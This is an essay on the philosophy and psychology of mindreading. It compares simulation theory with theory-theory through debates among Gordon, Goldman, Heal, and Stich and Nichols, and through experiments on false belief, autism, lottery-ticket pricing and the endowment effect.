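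Stich and Nichols develop an example of Gordon's in which a stranger approaches diners in a restaurant and starts speaking to them in a foreign language. Perhaps the stranger wants to ask something and believes that the diners speak only that language. Perhaps the stranger wants to impress them, or to make them laugh, and believes that speaking the language will do it. If the diners used any of these pairs of desire and belief in their own practical reasoning, they would decide to speak the language, so the test eliminates none of the pairs.

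The diners may be able to eliminate some explanations on other grounds. If they know that the stranger is dour and never jokes, they can rule out that the stranger wanted to make them laugh. They can also consider what the stranger has been able to see. Someone probably believes they have been insulted if a rude gesture was made to their face, but probably not if it was made behind their back. But many explanations will usually remain, including some that nobody has thought of.

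The account therefore needs a rule for choosing. According to Goldman, people assume that others are psychologically like them, and prefer to attribute beliefs that they find natural themselves. Gordon proposes a "principle of least pretending", by which people choose the explanation that requires them to depart least from the world as they see it. The diners will probably conclude that the stranger wants to ask them something, because that is why they would approach a strange table themselves.

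It is not always clear how to apply the principle. An observer who sees Ana at the old Mill Street stop can pretend to believe that buses still stop there, or can keep all their own beliefs and pretend to have arranged to meet a friend. Both explanations require little pretending, and Gordon gives no way to measure which requires less. Most people would choose the outdated belief, perhaps because they know that people often miss such announcements. If so, they are relying on information about people as well as simulation. The principle also makes explanations depend on the character of the person giving them, so a diner who loves showing off may well suspect the stranger of doing the same. Gordon and Goldman can accept this as a description of how people explain each other, even though it is poor advice.

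### From a pretend decision to a judgement about Ana

At the end of the simulation, the predictor has made a pretend decision to go to Mill Street. The predictor then has to judge that Ana will decide to go there. Gordon and Goldman disagree about how people take this step.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Goldman's account in three stages. The predictor first simulates Ana and arrives at the pretend decision. The predictor then notices this state by introspection, meaning directly and without inferring it from behaviour, and classifies it as a decision. Finally, the predictor attributes a decision of this kind to Ana. On this account, people can attribute decisions to others only if they can already recognise their own.

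Gordon thinks people can simulate others without introspection. Someone who wants to know how Mr Tees feels can imagine being themselves in his situation, but they can also imagine being Mr Tees, much as an actor becomes a character. Within that act of imagination, "I" refers to Mr Tees. Gordon holds that someone who does this is already representing Mr Tees as being in a certain state of mind, without separately judging that he is in it.

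People also make explicit judgements about what others believe, and Gordon explains these using an observation from the philosopher Gareth Evans. People find out whether they believe that Neptune has rings by asking whether Neptune has rings, not by inspecting their minds for a belief. If the answer is yes, they say that they believe it. Gordon calls this an ascent routine, since the person goes from a question about the world up to a statement about a belief. The routine also works inside a simulation. To settle whether Ana believes that the last bus leaves from Mill Street, the predictor imagines being in her position and asks, "Does the last bus leave from Mill Street?" If the answer from that position is yes, the predictor attributes the belief to Ana.

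Both accounts have faced objections about self-knowledge. Carruthers, in *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, asks what Goldman's predictors recognise their own states *as*. If they recognise a state as one that plays a certain role, such as leading to action, they are applying a theory of how the mind works. If not, it seems they must recognise it by a distinctive feeling, and Goldman did argue in 1993 that beliefs and other mental states have such feelings. Carruthers regards this as a return to the Cartesian view that people first learn what a mind is from their own case. Carruthers thinks people do know their own conscious thoughts without conscious inference, but compares this to a doctor who can see a tumour at once in the blur of an X-ray only because of prior medical knowledge.

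In 2006, Goldman proposed instead that introspection works like a sensor, which takes in the neural properties of a state and outputs its type. The person need not feel anything distinctive or know what role the state plays, so this account avoids the choice that Carruthers offered. It is less clear that it explains what people mean when they say that Ana has made a decision, since a device could sort states correctly without understanding what decisions do.

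Carruthers also argued that if people understand others through introspection, there should be people or animals that can introspect but cannot attribute mental states to others, and that no such people or animals exist. Nichols and Stich argued in 2003 that autistic people fit this description, but Carruthers rejects their reading of the evidence.

Davies reports Harris's observation that very young children are accurate about what they are currently thinking, pretending, seeing or wanting, as we would expect on Goldman's account. But Gopnik and Wellman point out that children who fail the false-belief task also tend to get their own past beliefs wrong, such as what they thought was in the crayon box before they looked. Harris answers that simulating a past self is like simulating another person, because the child has to set aside what they now know. That is reasonable, but the same children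 can often report their own past desires and perceptions, so simulation theorists would need to explain why a present belief is harder to set aside than a present desire.

Carruthers objects that Gordon's ascent routine covers too little, because people also know what they want, intend, fear and wonder about. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, which seeks a compromise between the two views, takes hoping as its example. If someone asks whether you hope that it will rain, there is no obvious question about the weather that will give you the answer. This matters for Ana, because the predictor needs to attribute a desire and a decision to her as well as a belief. Gordon replied in 2007 that the other attitudes have ascent routines too. People reuse whatever process would have led them to say something simpler, so someone ready to ask for a banana can say "I want a banana" instead.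 This may work for attitudes that people readily voice, but it is harder to see what the simpler utterance would be for wondering or for a half-formed intention.

The ascent routine is also not exclusive to simulation theory. Carruthers accepts that people check their long-standing beliefs this way, but explains the practice within theory-theory. On his view, asking oneself whether deforestation will be disastrous produces a conscious judgement, which one then uses folk psychology to recognise as a judgement.

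Perner (1994), in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, raises a further problem for Gordon. Someone who simulates Smith and says, within the simulation, that Dewey won the election might be representing Smith as believing this or as only pretending to, and the simulation sounds the same either way. Perner concludes that the predictor must decide beforehand which it is, and needs a theory to do so.

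Perner supports this with an experiment that extends the story of Maxi. John puts some chocolates on the top shelf and goes out, and someone moves them to the bottom shelf. John is sure he knows where they are, but he is wrong. In 1992, Perner and Deborrah Howes reported that five- and six-year-olds could say where John thought the chocolates were, but tended to say he would answer no if asked whether he knew. Davies suggested that the second question might have disturbed the simulation by making the children picture themselves talking to John, and that a fairer comparison would be to ask what he would say if asked where the chocolates were. Perner put that question to 30 children of about five, with pictures of the possible answers. He found that 70% correctly said John would name the top shelf, but only 33% said he would claim to know. Thirteen children got only the first of these right,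 and two got only the second right.

A child who imagined being John should find both questions easy. Gordon suggested that the children's knowledge that John was wrong had influenced their answers. But it did not influence most of them when they were asked where John thought the chocolates were, or where he would say they were. It seems more likely that they were applying the rule that nobody knows something that isn't so, and misapplying it to what John would say. Davies mentions that this rule might confuse someone trying to simulate John. Either way, the children were not relying on simulation alone.

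### Pretence, three-year-olds and autism

If people predict others by using pretend beliefs, then people who struggle to pretend should also struggle with mindreading. Gordon's 1986 paper used this idea to explain two findings about false belief.

Most three-year-olds expect Maxi to look where the chocolate really is. Gordon thought this was hard to explain on theory-theory, because children should be unable to predict actions at all before they acquired the theory, and should cope equally well with true and false beliefs once they had it. On simulation theory, a child who cannot yet adjust for other people's ignorance will treat whatever they take to be a fact as a fact for everyone.

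Stich and Nichols reply that simulation theory is compatible with this pattern but doesn't predict it. To simulate others, a child must learn to make decisions off-line and to supply pretend inputs, and could learn these in either order or together. Three-year-olds can apparently supply Maxi's desire for the chocolate, which they may not share, but not his belief, so they aren't just projecting their own states onto him. Simulation theorists can say that pretend desires come before pretend beliefs, but nothing in the theory requires this order. Theory-theorists can also explain the errors if children acquire the theory piece by piece. A child might know how beliefs and desires lead to action before knowing how people form beliefs, and assume in the meantime that everyone believes what is true.

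Simulation theorists also have trouble explaining when children pass the false-belief task. Leslie stressed that children can pretend by the age of two and a half, well before they pass it. If the task required only pretending, they should pass much sooner. Perhaps it is harder to pretend while setting aside one's own knowledge, but simulation theorists have to add this to their account.

Gordon's second finding came from the study by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, who gave the story of Sally and Anne to autistic children aged six to sixteen. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children gave the three-year-old's answer. Twelve of 14 children with Down's syndrome answered correctly, although their measured intelligence was lower on average, so the difficulty did not seem to come from low general ability. Autistic children were also well known to engage in little pretend play. Gordon concluded from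 these two facts that only children who can engage in pretend play can master the concept of belief.

Leslie, who worked on the study, explained the link differently. To understand that Mummy is pretending that a banana is a telephone, a child must be able to think about someone's attitude to a situation as well as the situation itself. The child needs the same ability to understand that Maxi believes the chocolate is in the box. Leslie speculated that autistic children have trouble with this kind of thought, which he called metarepresentation, and that this affects both their play and their mindreading. On this account, understanding pretence and understanding belief go together because both require the same concepts, and neither requires simulation. Stich and Nichols conclude that the autism findings do not favour either theory, since Leslie's explanation is at least as plausible as Gordon's.

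They assumed the findings were sound, which now looks doubtful. Several research teams have failed to reproduce the difference between autistic and non-autistic people on false-belief tasks. Other tests still show lower average scores among autistic people, but in large studies, including some by Baron-Cohen, around 40–60% of autistic participants scored in the unimpaired range or above average. Critics also question whether some of these tests measure mindreading well. The evidence about play is also weaker than Gordon's argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty as a failure to engage in *spontaneous* pretend play, and a child who rarely pretends unprompted may still be able to pretend. Few researchers would now say that autistic people in general lack a theory of mind, which undermines the main premise of any argument that treats them as unable to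 simulate.

Some of the difficulty may also come from differences between the predictor and the target. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, proposed that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, and called this the "double empathy problem". Later studies have mostly found that non-autistic people read autistic people poorly. Simulation theory can explain this, because people who use their own minds as models should predict less well the more the other person's mind differs from theirs. But theory-theory can explain it too, since people who learned their theory mostly from minds like their own would apply it badly to different ones. Evidence that autistic people reliably read one another better than non-autistic people read them would support simulation theory more strongly, but the experimental results on that are mixed.

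## Whether simulation differs from applying a theory

In the wind tunnel comparison, the predictor's own mind corresponds to the model plane. But engineers also simulate planes on computers, which calculate the airflow from the equations of aerodynamics. Such a program goes through a series of states that match those of the plane, yet everything in its output comes from the theory that the programmers put in. If people simulate each other in this way, simulation theory does not differ from theory-theory.

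In a 1989 passage that Davies quotes, Goldman addressed this by distinguishing theory-driven from process-driven simulation. In a theory-driven simulation, stored information about the target determines what happens at every stage, as in the computer program. In a process-driven one, such as a wind-tunnel test, the simulator goes through the same kind of process as the target. Goldman holds that people's simulations of each other can be process-driven. Whether this keeps simulation theory distinct from theory-theory depends partly on what "simulation" and "theory" mean.

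### Defining simulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy arrives at a definition of simulation by testing simpler ones against examples. On the simplest definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in significant respects, such as its content, how it feels, or its basis in the brain. This is too broad because resemblance runs in both directions. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and a friend imagines one without seeing one. The friend's image seems to simulate Lisa's experience, but by this definition Lisa would also be simulating her friend just by looking at the banana.

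Goldman's 2006 definition avoids this by requiring that the simulating state have the function of resembling the state it simulates. Visual images plausibly have the function of resembling visual experiences, but visual experiences don't have the function of resembling images. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that this still doesn't distinguish simulation from theory. Suppose a super-reasoner called Rosanna knows so much about vision that she can produce an image of a yellow banana by reasoning alone. Her image resembles Lisa's experience and has the function of doing so, but she produced it from stored information, which is how theory-theorists think mindreading works.

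Hurley proposed to define simulation by reuse instead. People use their visual system when they see, and reuse it when they picture something. On this definition Rosanna isn't simulating Lisa, because she relies on general reasoning, not her visual system. Goldman replied with an example in which Lisa looks at the banana while her friend pictures the Golden Gate Bridge. The friend is reusing the same kind of visual system that Lisa is using, but nobody would call the image of a bridge a simulation of seeing a banana.

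The encyclopedia therefore combines the two ideas. A mental state M* is a simulation of a mental state M if and only if:

1. M* resembles M in some significant respects;
2. the process that generates M uses a mechanism of a certain type for its primary function; and
3. the process that generates M* reuses a mechanism of the same type for a different function.

In Ana's case, M is her decision to go to Mill Street, and the mechanism is the practical reasoning system, whose primary function is to make one's own decisions. A predictor who runs this system on borrowed beliefs and desires reaches a pretend decision to go to Mill Street, which meets all three conditions. If the predictor instead derives the answer from principles, they form only a belief about Ana's decision and do not reuse the system.

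Heal thinks a definition of simulation shouldn't mention mechanisms. Suppose people have one system for making real decisions and another that follows exactly the same principles but works only on imagined beliefs and desires. Pretend decisions from the second system would not count as simulations on the combined definition, though they seem to be what simulation theorists had in mind. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that it is more economical to suppose there is one system, and that imagination draws freely on people's real beliefs. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and really believes that people in France speak French, will conclude within the imagined scenario that people in Rome speak French. Such inferences make two sealed-off systems unlikely, but they don't rule out a second system with access to the first one's beliefs.

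The definition also doesn't require the simulator to have anyone in mind. If Napoleon pictured a red apple in 1815, his image counts as a simulation of the experience of anyone who sees a red apple today. The encyclopedia's reply is that "simulation" is a technical term, which need not match ordinary usage any more than physicists' "curved space" does. This is fair, but it means simulation theorists have to show both that people have simulated states in this sense and that people rely on these states to read minds.

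### The collapse argument

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is itself a way of applying a theory.

1. If I imagine being a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, the answer that comes to mind depends on what I know about bridges.
2. Imagining that I have someone else's beliefs works in the same way.
3. So the answer that comes to mind when I imagine having someone else's beliefs depends on what I know about minds.
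4. This knowledge must be something like a theory.
5. So anyone who predicts others by simulating them is applying a theory of minds.

The first premise is hard to deny. Someone who thinks that no bridge can hold more than its own weight will imagine a two-ton bridge collapsing under a three-ton elephant, whether or not a real bridge would collapse.

Heal and Goldman rejected the second premise. People are so similar to each other that one person can simulate another by going through the same process, without needing a theory of it. They can imagine being a bridge only by using information about bridges, because they are nothing like one.

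Frank Jackson answered in 1999 that the predictor must then be assuming that Ana is similar to them. This assumption would have to come from a general principle about human psychology, such as that people are psychologically alike, and such a principle is a piece of theory.

The encyclopedia's reply is that a process can depend on a fact that nobody represents. Salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, without representing that structure. In the same way, the prediction comes out right because Ana and the predictor are similar, and the predictor need not have any view about that similarity.

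This seems right for predictions that people make automatically. It is less convincing when the predictor stops to consider whether Ana is similar enough, or adjusts for her looser attitude to money, because the predictor is then thinking about how people differ. But even if every predictor held Jackson's principle, they would still need their own practical reasoning to get from Ana's beliefs and desires to her decision. Similarly, an engineer has to believe that the model will behave like the plane, but still finds out what the plane will do by testing the model in the wind tunnel, not by calculating it.

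### A theory built into the mechanism

Davies describes a threat that is harder to dismiss, because it would remain even if predictors had no beliefs about similarity. It comes from his account of tacit knowledge, which builds on a suggestion by Gareth Evans. On this account, a person tacitly knows a theory if each of its principles has a matching part of the person's mind, which links starting points to conclusions in the way that the principle links premises to conclusions. Changing one of these parts would change all the conclusions that depend on the matching principle and leave the rest as they were.

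A predictor might simulate Ana by imagining "I want to catch the last bus" and "I believe it leaves from Mill Street", and arrive at "I intend to go to Mill Street". These are thoughts about mental states, and the parts of the predictor's decision-making system that link them may correspond one by one to principles about what people with certain beliefs and desires intend to do. If so, the predictor tacitly knows a psychological theory, even though they have only run their own decision-making.

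Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, makes the same point with a deliberately absurd example. Suppose people could disconnect their own hearts, or carry a spare, and feed in pretend inputs to predict how someone else's heart will behave. If they were told that the other person had just climbed three flights of stairs, the answer "120 beats per minute" would come to mind. The heart's size, layout and muscle resilience would each affect a whole group of these predictions, much as each axiom of a theory affects a group of theorems. By the account of tacit knowledge, anyone who could consult a heart this way would have a theory of hearts.

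Heal notices that this would be an unusual theory. It would be guaranteed to be true, provided that people's hearts are alike, and nobody could forget part of it. She thinks these features make the knowledge better than the ordinary kind, and give us no reason to deny that it is tacit theory. But they matter more than this suggests, because theory-theorists allow that the information behind mindreading may be false, even about the person who has it, whereas a heart can't misrepresent its own workings. Experiments might detect this difference in the mistakes that people could make, and psychologists have tried to do so using people's wrong predictions.

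Davies's own response is to distinguish two things a predictor might imagine. One is "I believe that the bus leaves from Mill Street". The other is simply that the bus leaves from Mill Street, imagined as someone who believed it would think it. A mechanism that moves from one thought about buses to another doesn't embody principles about minds, because none of the thoughts it handles are about minds.

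Perner draws a similar line between reasoning about a problem and reasoning about a mind that is reasoning about the problem. Suppose Sven believes that all Italians like pasta, and hears that Maria is Italian. A predictor can take these two claims as pretend premises, conclude that Maria likes pasta, and attribute this belief to Sven. Alternatively, the predictor can apply the principle that anyone who believes that all Italians like pasta, and that Maria is Italian, will believe that Maria likes pasta. Both methods give the same answer, but the first involves reasoning about Italians and the second involves reasoning about Sven. Following Heal, Perner suspects that the second method is practical only for textbook inferences like this one, because in everyday reasoning people use abilities whose rules, if there are any, they don't know.

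Heal doubts that Davies's distinction prevents the collapse. Unless predictors lose track of the difference between themselves and others, they start with a thought about Ana's beliefs, then think about buses, and finish with a thought about what she will do. The process as a whole still links thoughts about minds to thoughts about minds, and the pattern of those links determines whether there is tacit knowledge.

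The alternative is to be stricter about what counts as a theory. Goldman suggested in 1992 that theory-theorists must credit people with information about causal generalisations. Someone might also require that the information be stored in sentences. But refuting such a narrow version of theory-theory would, as before, give little support to simulation. Stich and Nichols ask only whether the information is separate from the practical reasoning system. On their test, as Heal observes, someone who predicts others by running their own mind off-line is simulating, while someone who does it by running a spare mind is using a theory. Heal doubts that much of philosophical importance depends on this. For psychologists, though, the difference is substantial. If people have only one system, damage to their own decision-making should also damage their predictions of other people's decisions, whereas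 if they have two, they could lose one ability and keep the other.

### Thinking about the same things

Heal's solution is to stop treating the dispute as one about hidden mechanisms. Theory-theorists assume that knowing about bank rates and knowing about people's thoughts about bank rates could be entirely separate. Heal denies this and holds that the ability to think about someone's thoughts extends the ability to think about what those thoughts are about.

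Heal compares thinking about other people's thoughts to thinking about possibilities. Someone who wonders what will happen if it rains uses the same understanding of rain as someone who judges that it is raining. Even if different brain areas were active in the two cases, it would make no sense to conclude that people have one theory of actual rain and another of possible rain. Heal later gave the name "co-cognition" to thinking about the same subject matter as the target. To work out what Ana will conclude from her belief about the stop, the predictor has to think about buses and streets. Perner cites a chess master who advised players to forget the opponent and concentrate on the board.

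Heal allows that people know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she thinks they lack a theory that specifies what a particular set of beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire. Such a theory would have to specify which of a person's countless other beliefs are relevant in each case. Researchers in artificial intelligence call a version of this the frame problem, and they had found it very difficult. Theory-theorists have to suppose that children have tacitly solved it, in addition to being able to think sensibly themselves. This is one of the best arguments for simulation, because predictors who think the matter through for themselves don't need a stored solution.

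Heal also claims that thinking about others' thoughts requires us to co-cognise "in usual and central cases", and that this is an a priori truth, meaning one that doesn't rest on experiments. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, argue that her claim is false on two readings and trivial on a third.

They say that if co-cognising requires a reasonable grasp of the subject, people can work out what others believe without it. In their example, Jack is an atheist who knows nothing about Pam's New Age religion. He hears that Pam believes that Sam's karma has been "prigilated to his nsisim", along with half a dozen other beliefs in the same vocabulary. If these beliefs are linked in the right way, Jack can infer that Pam believes Sam will lose his "Clear", without knowing what any of it means.

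Heal answered that Jack still co-cognises in a thin sense, because he understands words like "if" and "not". Nichols and Stich therefore invented Cam, whose sect has its own logical words. Jack learns that when members of the sect have held a belief of the form "p \* q" for more than three days, they come to hold one of the form "%q". Cam has held such a belief for several weeks, so Jack can predict Cam's new belief without understanding any word or symbol in it.

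The remaining reading is that people usually co-cognise and would have great difficulty if they couldn't. Nichols and Stich agree, but think this so obvious that nobody has ever denied it. They had already written that, if asked who their wives would name as the third president of the United States, they would first answer the question for themselves.

The examples refute the claim that co-cognition is strictly necessary. But Jack succeeds with Cam only because someone told him a rule that covers exactly the inference Cam makes, and nobody has such rules for everything Ana might believe. So Heal seems right about ordinary prediction. However, co-cognition is a less complete account of predicting decisions than of predicting beliefs. Thinking about buses and streets will show the predictor what follows from Ana's belief, but not whether she would rather take a taxi.

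Nichols and Stich also correct Heal's explanation of why co-cognition works. Heal thought it works because people are rational, in the sense that their thoughts tend to follow the real connections between things. But if Pam and Sam share the same thoroughly mistaken religion, they can still predict each other's religious beliefs very well. Co-cognition requires people to reason alike, whether or not their reasoning leads to the truth.

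### One name for several processes

Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, had already argued that "simulation" covers too many different things to be useful. They call one of these actual-situation simulation, and they think it obvious that people sometimes do it. An Ames room, for example, is distorted so that things look the wrong size through its viewing window, and a dog may look larger than a man. The easiest way to predict how the room will look to someone else is to look through the window oneself. Someone who wants to know what a friend will get for 123 + 456 + 789 can also just do the sum.

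Predicting Ana's decision is different, because the predictor isn't in her situation and doesn't share her belief. Gordon and Goldman propose that people predict such decisions through a process that Stich and Nichols call pretence-driven off-line simulation. People do sums to predict other people's answers, but that is no evidence that they can also simulate in this way. Even if one mental system works on pretend inputs, we can't assume that every other system does. For example, people might be able to draw inferences from pretend beliefs but unable to make decisions from pretend desires.

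Even someone who predicts others by using a tacit theory will probably do something that resembles simulation. Suppose that during Bill Clinton's presidency someone had asked Nichols who Stich would expect to become president if Clinton died. Nichols could not answer from a theory of how people update their beliefs unless he also knew who Stich thought was vice president. Stich and Nichols suggest that people normally fill such gaps by assuming that others share their own beliefs. This relies on a similarity between people, and Heal had broadly described simulation as relying on such a similarity. If this counts as simulation, simulation theory is easily shown to be right, but how people predict decisions remains open.

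Heal agreed in 1998 that the word "simulation" should be dropped, while Goldman and others kept it. The combined definition partly answers the case for dropping it. A person who looks into the Ames room or does the sum is using their own abilities in the normal way, not reusing them, and a person who assumes that others share their beliefs need not be reusing anything, so neither is simulating on that definition. But Stich and Nichols are right that researchers must study each mental system separately, and that evidence about one process doesn't automatically support claims about another.

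Stich and Nichols are less impressed by Heal's proposal that people can simulate only rational connections between thoughts. Heal doesn't require these connections to meet the standards of logic or statistics, and they complain that she gives no way of telling in advance which departures from those standards are acceptable. She could then call any process rational if people predict it correctly and irrational if they don't.

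### Which account is simpler

Gordon argued that simulation theory is simpler than theory-theory. Stich and Nichols replied that simulation needs no additional database of principles, but theory-theory needs no additional control mechanism, so only working models could show which account is simpler.

Barker's *Computer Modeling and the Fate of Folk Psychology* describes ProtoThinker, a program that converses in simple English and draws inferences. One version predicts beliefs by simulation. When told that Brown is intelligent and believes that Smith is a banker and that every banker is rich, it takes Brown's beliefs as its own premises, infers that Smith is not poor, and answers that Brown believes this. If it is not told that Brown is intelligent, it doesn't reason as far and replies that it can't tell. Green shares Brown's beliefs but also believes that Smith is not wealthy, so the program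 finds a contradiction and declines to answer questions about Green.

Barker needed only a little extra code to give the program this ability. Building a version that did equally well by applying psychological principles through ordinary reasoning turned out to be much harder. Some principles predict that people will draw an inference unless it contradicts something else they believe, and the program cannot apply these until it has worked through people's inferences to look for contradictions. After many failed attempts, Barker gave the theory module its own copy of the program's whole reasoning system and its own off-line mechanism. In this program, at least, applying a theory also required an added control mechanism. The theory version needed hundreds of times more computing resources than the simulation version.

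Barker concludes that simulation theory will probably prove simpler, but adds that researchers should try other designs first, including neural networks. This caution is justified because much of the result follows from how Barker set up the comparison. Both versions had to predict equally well, whereas a real theory of mind might be simpler and get unusual cases wrong. Whether the larger version uses a theory is also debatable, since it contains a spare mind of the kind Heal imagined and no written psychological principles. Barker counts it as a theory because a programmer could change the spare mind without changing how the program itself reasons, which would leave the program with false expectations about minds like its own.

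It is also unclear whether needing an off-line mechanism counts against simulation. Barker points out that children already pretend, so they may have the mechanism before they need it for mindreading. Leslie would reply that pretending itself requires some understanding of minds. ProtoThinker could also predict only beliefs. To predict whether Ana will wait for the bus or call a taxi, either version would need a way to weigh one desire against another, which Barker had not yet added.

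## Wrong predictions as a test between the accounts

If people predict decisions from a theory, they should make mistakes wherever the theory is false or incomplete. If they run their own decision-making off-line, it should show its usual quirks, even ones they don't know about, just as an engineer will see a kind of turbulence in a wind tunnel without ever having heard of it.

In 1992, Stich and Nichols used this difference to argue against simulation theory. They call a capacity cognitively penetrable if people's knowledge or ignorance of its subject matter affects how well they exercise it. They borrowed the term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who used it more strictly. A folk-psychology module with no access to the person's other beliefs would be impenetrable in Pylyshyn's sense but penetrable in theirs, because gaps in the module's own information would still cause mistakes.

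With the conditions that they added in later papers, the argument runs as follows.

1. If people predict decisions by simulation, they do not rely on information about how people decide, so gaps in that information cannot make their predictions wrong.
2. A simulation can then go wrong in only two ways. Either the predictor's practical reasoning system works differently from the target's, or the predictor gives it the wrong pretend beliefs and desires.
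3. Some psychological effects are unknown to most people, and predictors regularly misjudge the decisions that these effects influence.
4. In at least some of these cases, the predictor's mind works like the target's and the predictor has the right inputs.
5. So in those cases people do not predict decisions by simulation.

The argument relies on wrong predictions because correct ones do little to distinguish the accounts. Someone who predicts correctly may be simulating or may have a good tacit theory. Theory-theorists can explain the wrong predictions by saying that folk psychology contains no information about the effect people failed to predict.

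Heal showed that the first premise needs care, because simulation protects people against ignorance but not against false beliefs. Suppose someone wants to predict whether a devout Catholic will accept a job in a hospital that performs abortions. If the predictor wrongly believes that devout Catholics think they would go to hell for working there, the simulation will start from the wrong beliefs. If a friend has assured the predictor that the target will accept, the predictor may ignore the simulation's result. Stich and Nichols accepted this in 1997 and withdrew their claim that simulation is cognitively impenetrable. But the premise requires only that simulation protect against ignorance, and Heal agreed that false beliefs of this kind probably did not explain the errors in the experiments.

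Stich and Nichols gave three examples of effects that people fail to predict. Shoppers who compare identical garments strongly prefer those on the right, and deny that position influenced them. People who are told after a test that they are good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones still believe it after the experimenter reveals that the test was a sham. The third example, about lottery tickets, drew most of the later research.

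### The price of a lottery ticket

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds warrant. She thought that features of games of skill, such as making a choice, would make people overconfident in games of chance. One of her studies used $1 tickets for an office football pool, each showing a picture of a player. According to Clark and Wohl (2021), 27 office workers chose a ticket, and the experimenter gave 26 others a ticket matched to a chosen one. The day before the game, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

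Stich described this situation to large undergraduate classes and asked them what they would do. Almost none of the students predicted the difference. Harris and Goldman objected that the students had the wrong inputs. Langer's participants knew only about their own ticket and had owned it for days, whereas the students heard about both groups at once and answered a minute or two later. Stich and Nichols conceded that the objection was fair.

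Nichols, Stich and colleagues (1996), in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, designed an experiment to meet the objection. They first checked whether the delay mattered. Thirty people came in one at a time to judge whether 15 sentences were grammatical, and each received a ticket in a lottery with a $30 prize. Half chose their ticket from three, and the experimenter handed the others theirs. About five minutes later, he said he might need to buy some tickets back and asked each person to set a price. On average, the choosers asked for $6.29 and the others for $1.60.

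The researchers then filmed an accomplice going through the same procedure, once choosing his ticket and once being given it, and showed each film to a different group. The 77 observers predicted how the man would judge each sentence and what price he would set. On average they predicted $7.82 when he had chosen and $9.37 when he had not. Some guesses were absurdly high, and without those above $15 the averages were $4.62 when he had chosen and $3.47 when he had not. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the observers predicted 84% of the grammar judgements correctly.

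Nichols and colleagues concluded that the observers were not simulating. The observers came from the same population as the 30 participants and had seen everything that happened. But their guesses varied so widely that only a large difference could have reached significance. In the trimmed figures, they expected the chooser to ask for $1.15 more, about a quarter of the gap among the real participants. This is poor prediction, but it does not show that they expected no difference. Because the man in the films was acting, their guesses could be compared only with the average prices other people asked, not with a real decision of his.

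### Whether choice raises the price

In 1995, Anton Kühberger, Perner and two colleagues tried to reproduce Langer's result and the later one in four experiments, and failed every time. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes them as saying that the literature on social psychology and decision theory contained no replications of Langer's lottery study.

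Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) replied in the same issue with *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, a year before the chapter they were defending came out. They suggested that Austrians might respond differently from Americans, who are more inclined to hold individuals responsible for outcomes. They also cited related findings, including one by Wortman, who told participants that a red and a blue marble stood for two prizes, one more attractive than the other. People who drew a marble from a can without looking felt they had more influence over its colour than people for whom the experimenter drew it.

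Nichols and colleagues mainly replied that the argument does not need an effect that is easy to reproduce. The observers saw on film whatever made their own participants ask for more when they had chosen, so a simulation should have reproduced the effect. They argued that a subtle cause does not excuse the failure, because people rely on equally subtle cues when they predict whether a driver will let them merge. Kühberger and Perner had also suggested that seeing the man might have led the observers to go by his behaviour instead of simulating him. Nichols and colleagues answered that people can usually see those whose behaviour they predict, so if this were right, simulation would play little part in everyday prediction.

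The main reply works only if choice raised the prices in their experiment. Selling prices differ greatly from person to person, and with 15 people in each group, a few high prices could have produced the gap by chance. In that case the films contained nothing for the observers to detect, and no method of prediction would have helped them.

Later evidence about the effect of choice is mixed. Wohl and Enzle (2002), in *The Deployment of Personal Luck*, found among 50 people that having a choice in a game of chance made them feel luckier and more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, expected to confirm such findings, but in 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants they found no evidence that choice causes an illusion of control. In one experiment, people received 50 cents and decided how much to bet on a number from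 1 to 6. They bet 21 cents on average whether they had picked the number or received it at random. When the numbers had different chances of winning, choosers bet 25 cents and the others 20, which shows that bets could reflect a real advantage.

Choice did seem to matter when people had to state a probability. In a lottery with three boxes, one of which contained a dollar, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, and people who did not choose gave theirs 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues traced such differences to people's existing beliefs. In the last two experiments, about a third and a quarter, respectively, of the participants questioned before any choice thought some boxes were more likely to win, although the instructions said all were equal. Someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will pick it if they can and then rate it highly, without the choice having created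 any illusion.

These experiments measured bets, feelings and estimates but not resale prices, so they are evidence against Langer's explanation more than against her figures. Klusowski and colleagues suggest that people may have asked more for the tickets they chose because they liked the player on the card, or because they expected to regret selling a ticket they had chosen if it won. The second explanation would also fit the lottery with the $30 prize. If it is correct, simulation theorists still have to explain why the observers did not anticipate the regret, when people seem to have no trouble imagining how Mr Tees feels about missing his plane by five minutes.

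So far, two attempts using resale prices have produced Langer's effect, one of them with 30 people, but four attempts have failed. Observers' failure to predict the effect is weak evidence while researchers cannot produce it reliably, so the argument needs a different effect.

### Mugs, garments and discredited tests

Nichols and colleagues found a better example in an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler on the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. Students examined a mug with their university's logo. About half of them then imagined owning it and marked, for amounts from 25 cents to $10, whether they would rather keep the mug or take the money. Afterwards everyone received a mug and a real offer to trade it for money. In one group, students had predicted that they would trade at $3.73 on average, but they actually wanted $5.40. Students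 who had made no prediction wanted $6.46.

In this case the predictor and the target are the same person a few minutes apart, so simulation theorists can't blame the error on a difference between their minds and must blame the inputs to the simulation. Nichols and colleagues argue that if people cannot even pretend to own a mug they have just examined, it is a mystery why their predictions are right so often. Simulation theorists could answer that owning something creates an attachment that pretending to own it does not. That is plausible, but anyone who gives this answer concedes that some of the states behind people's decisions cannot be pretended at will.

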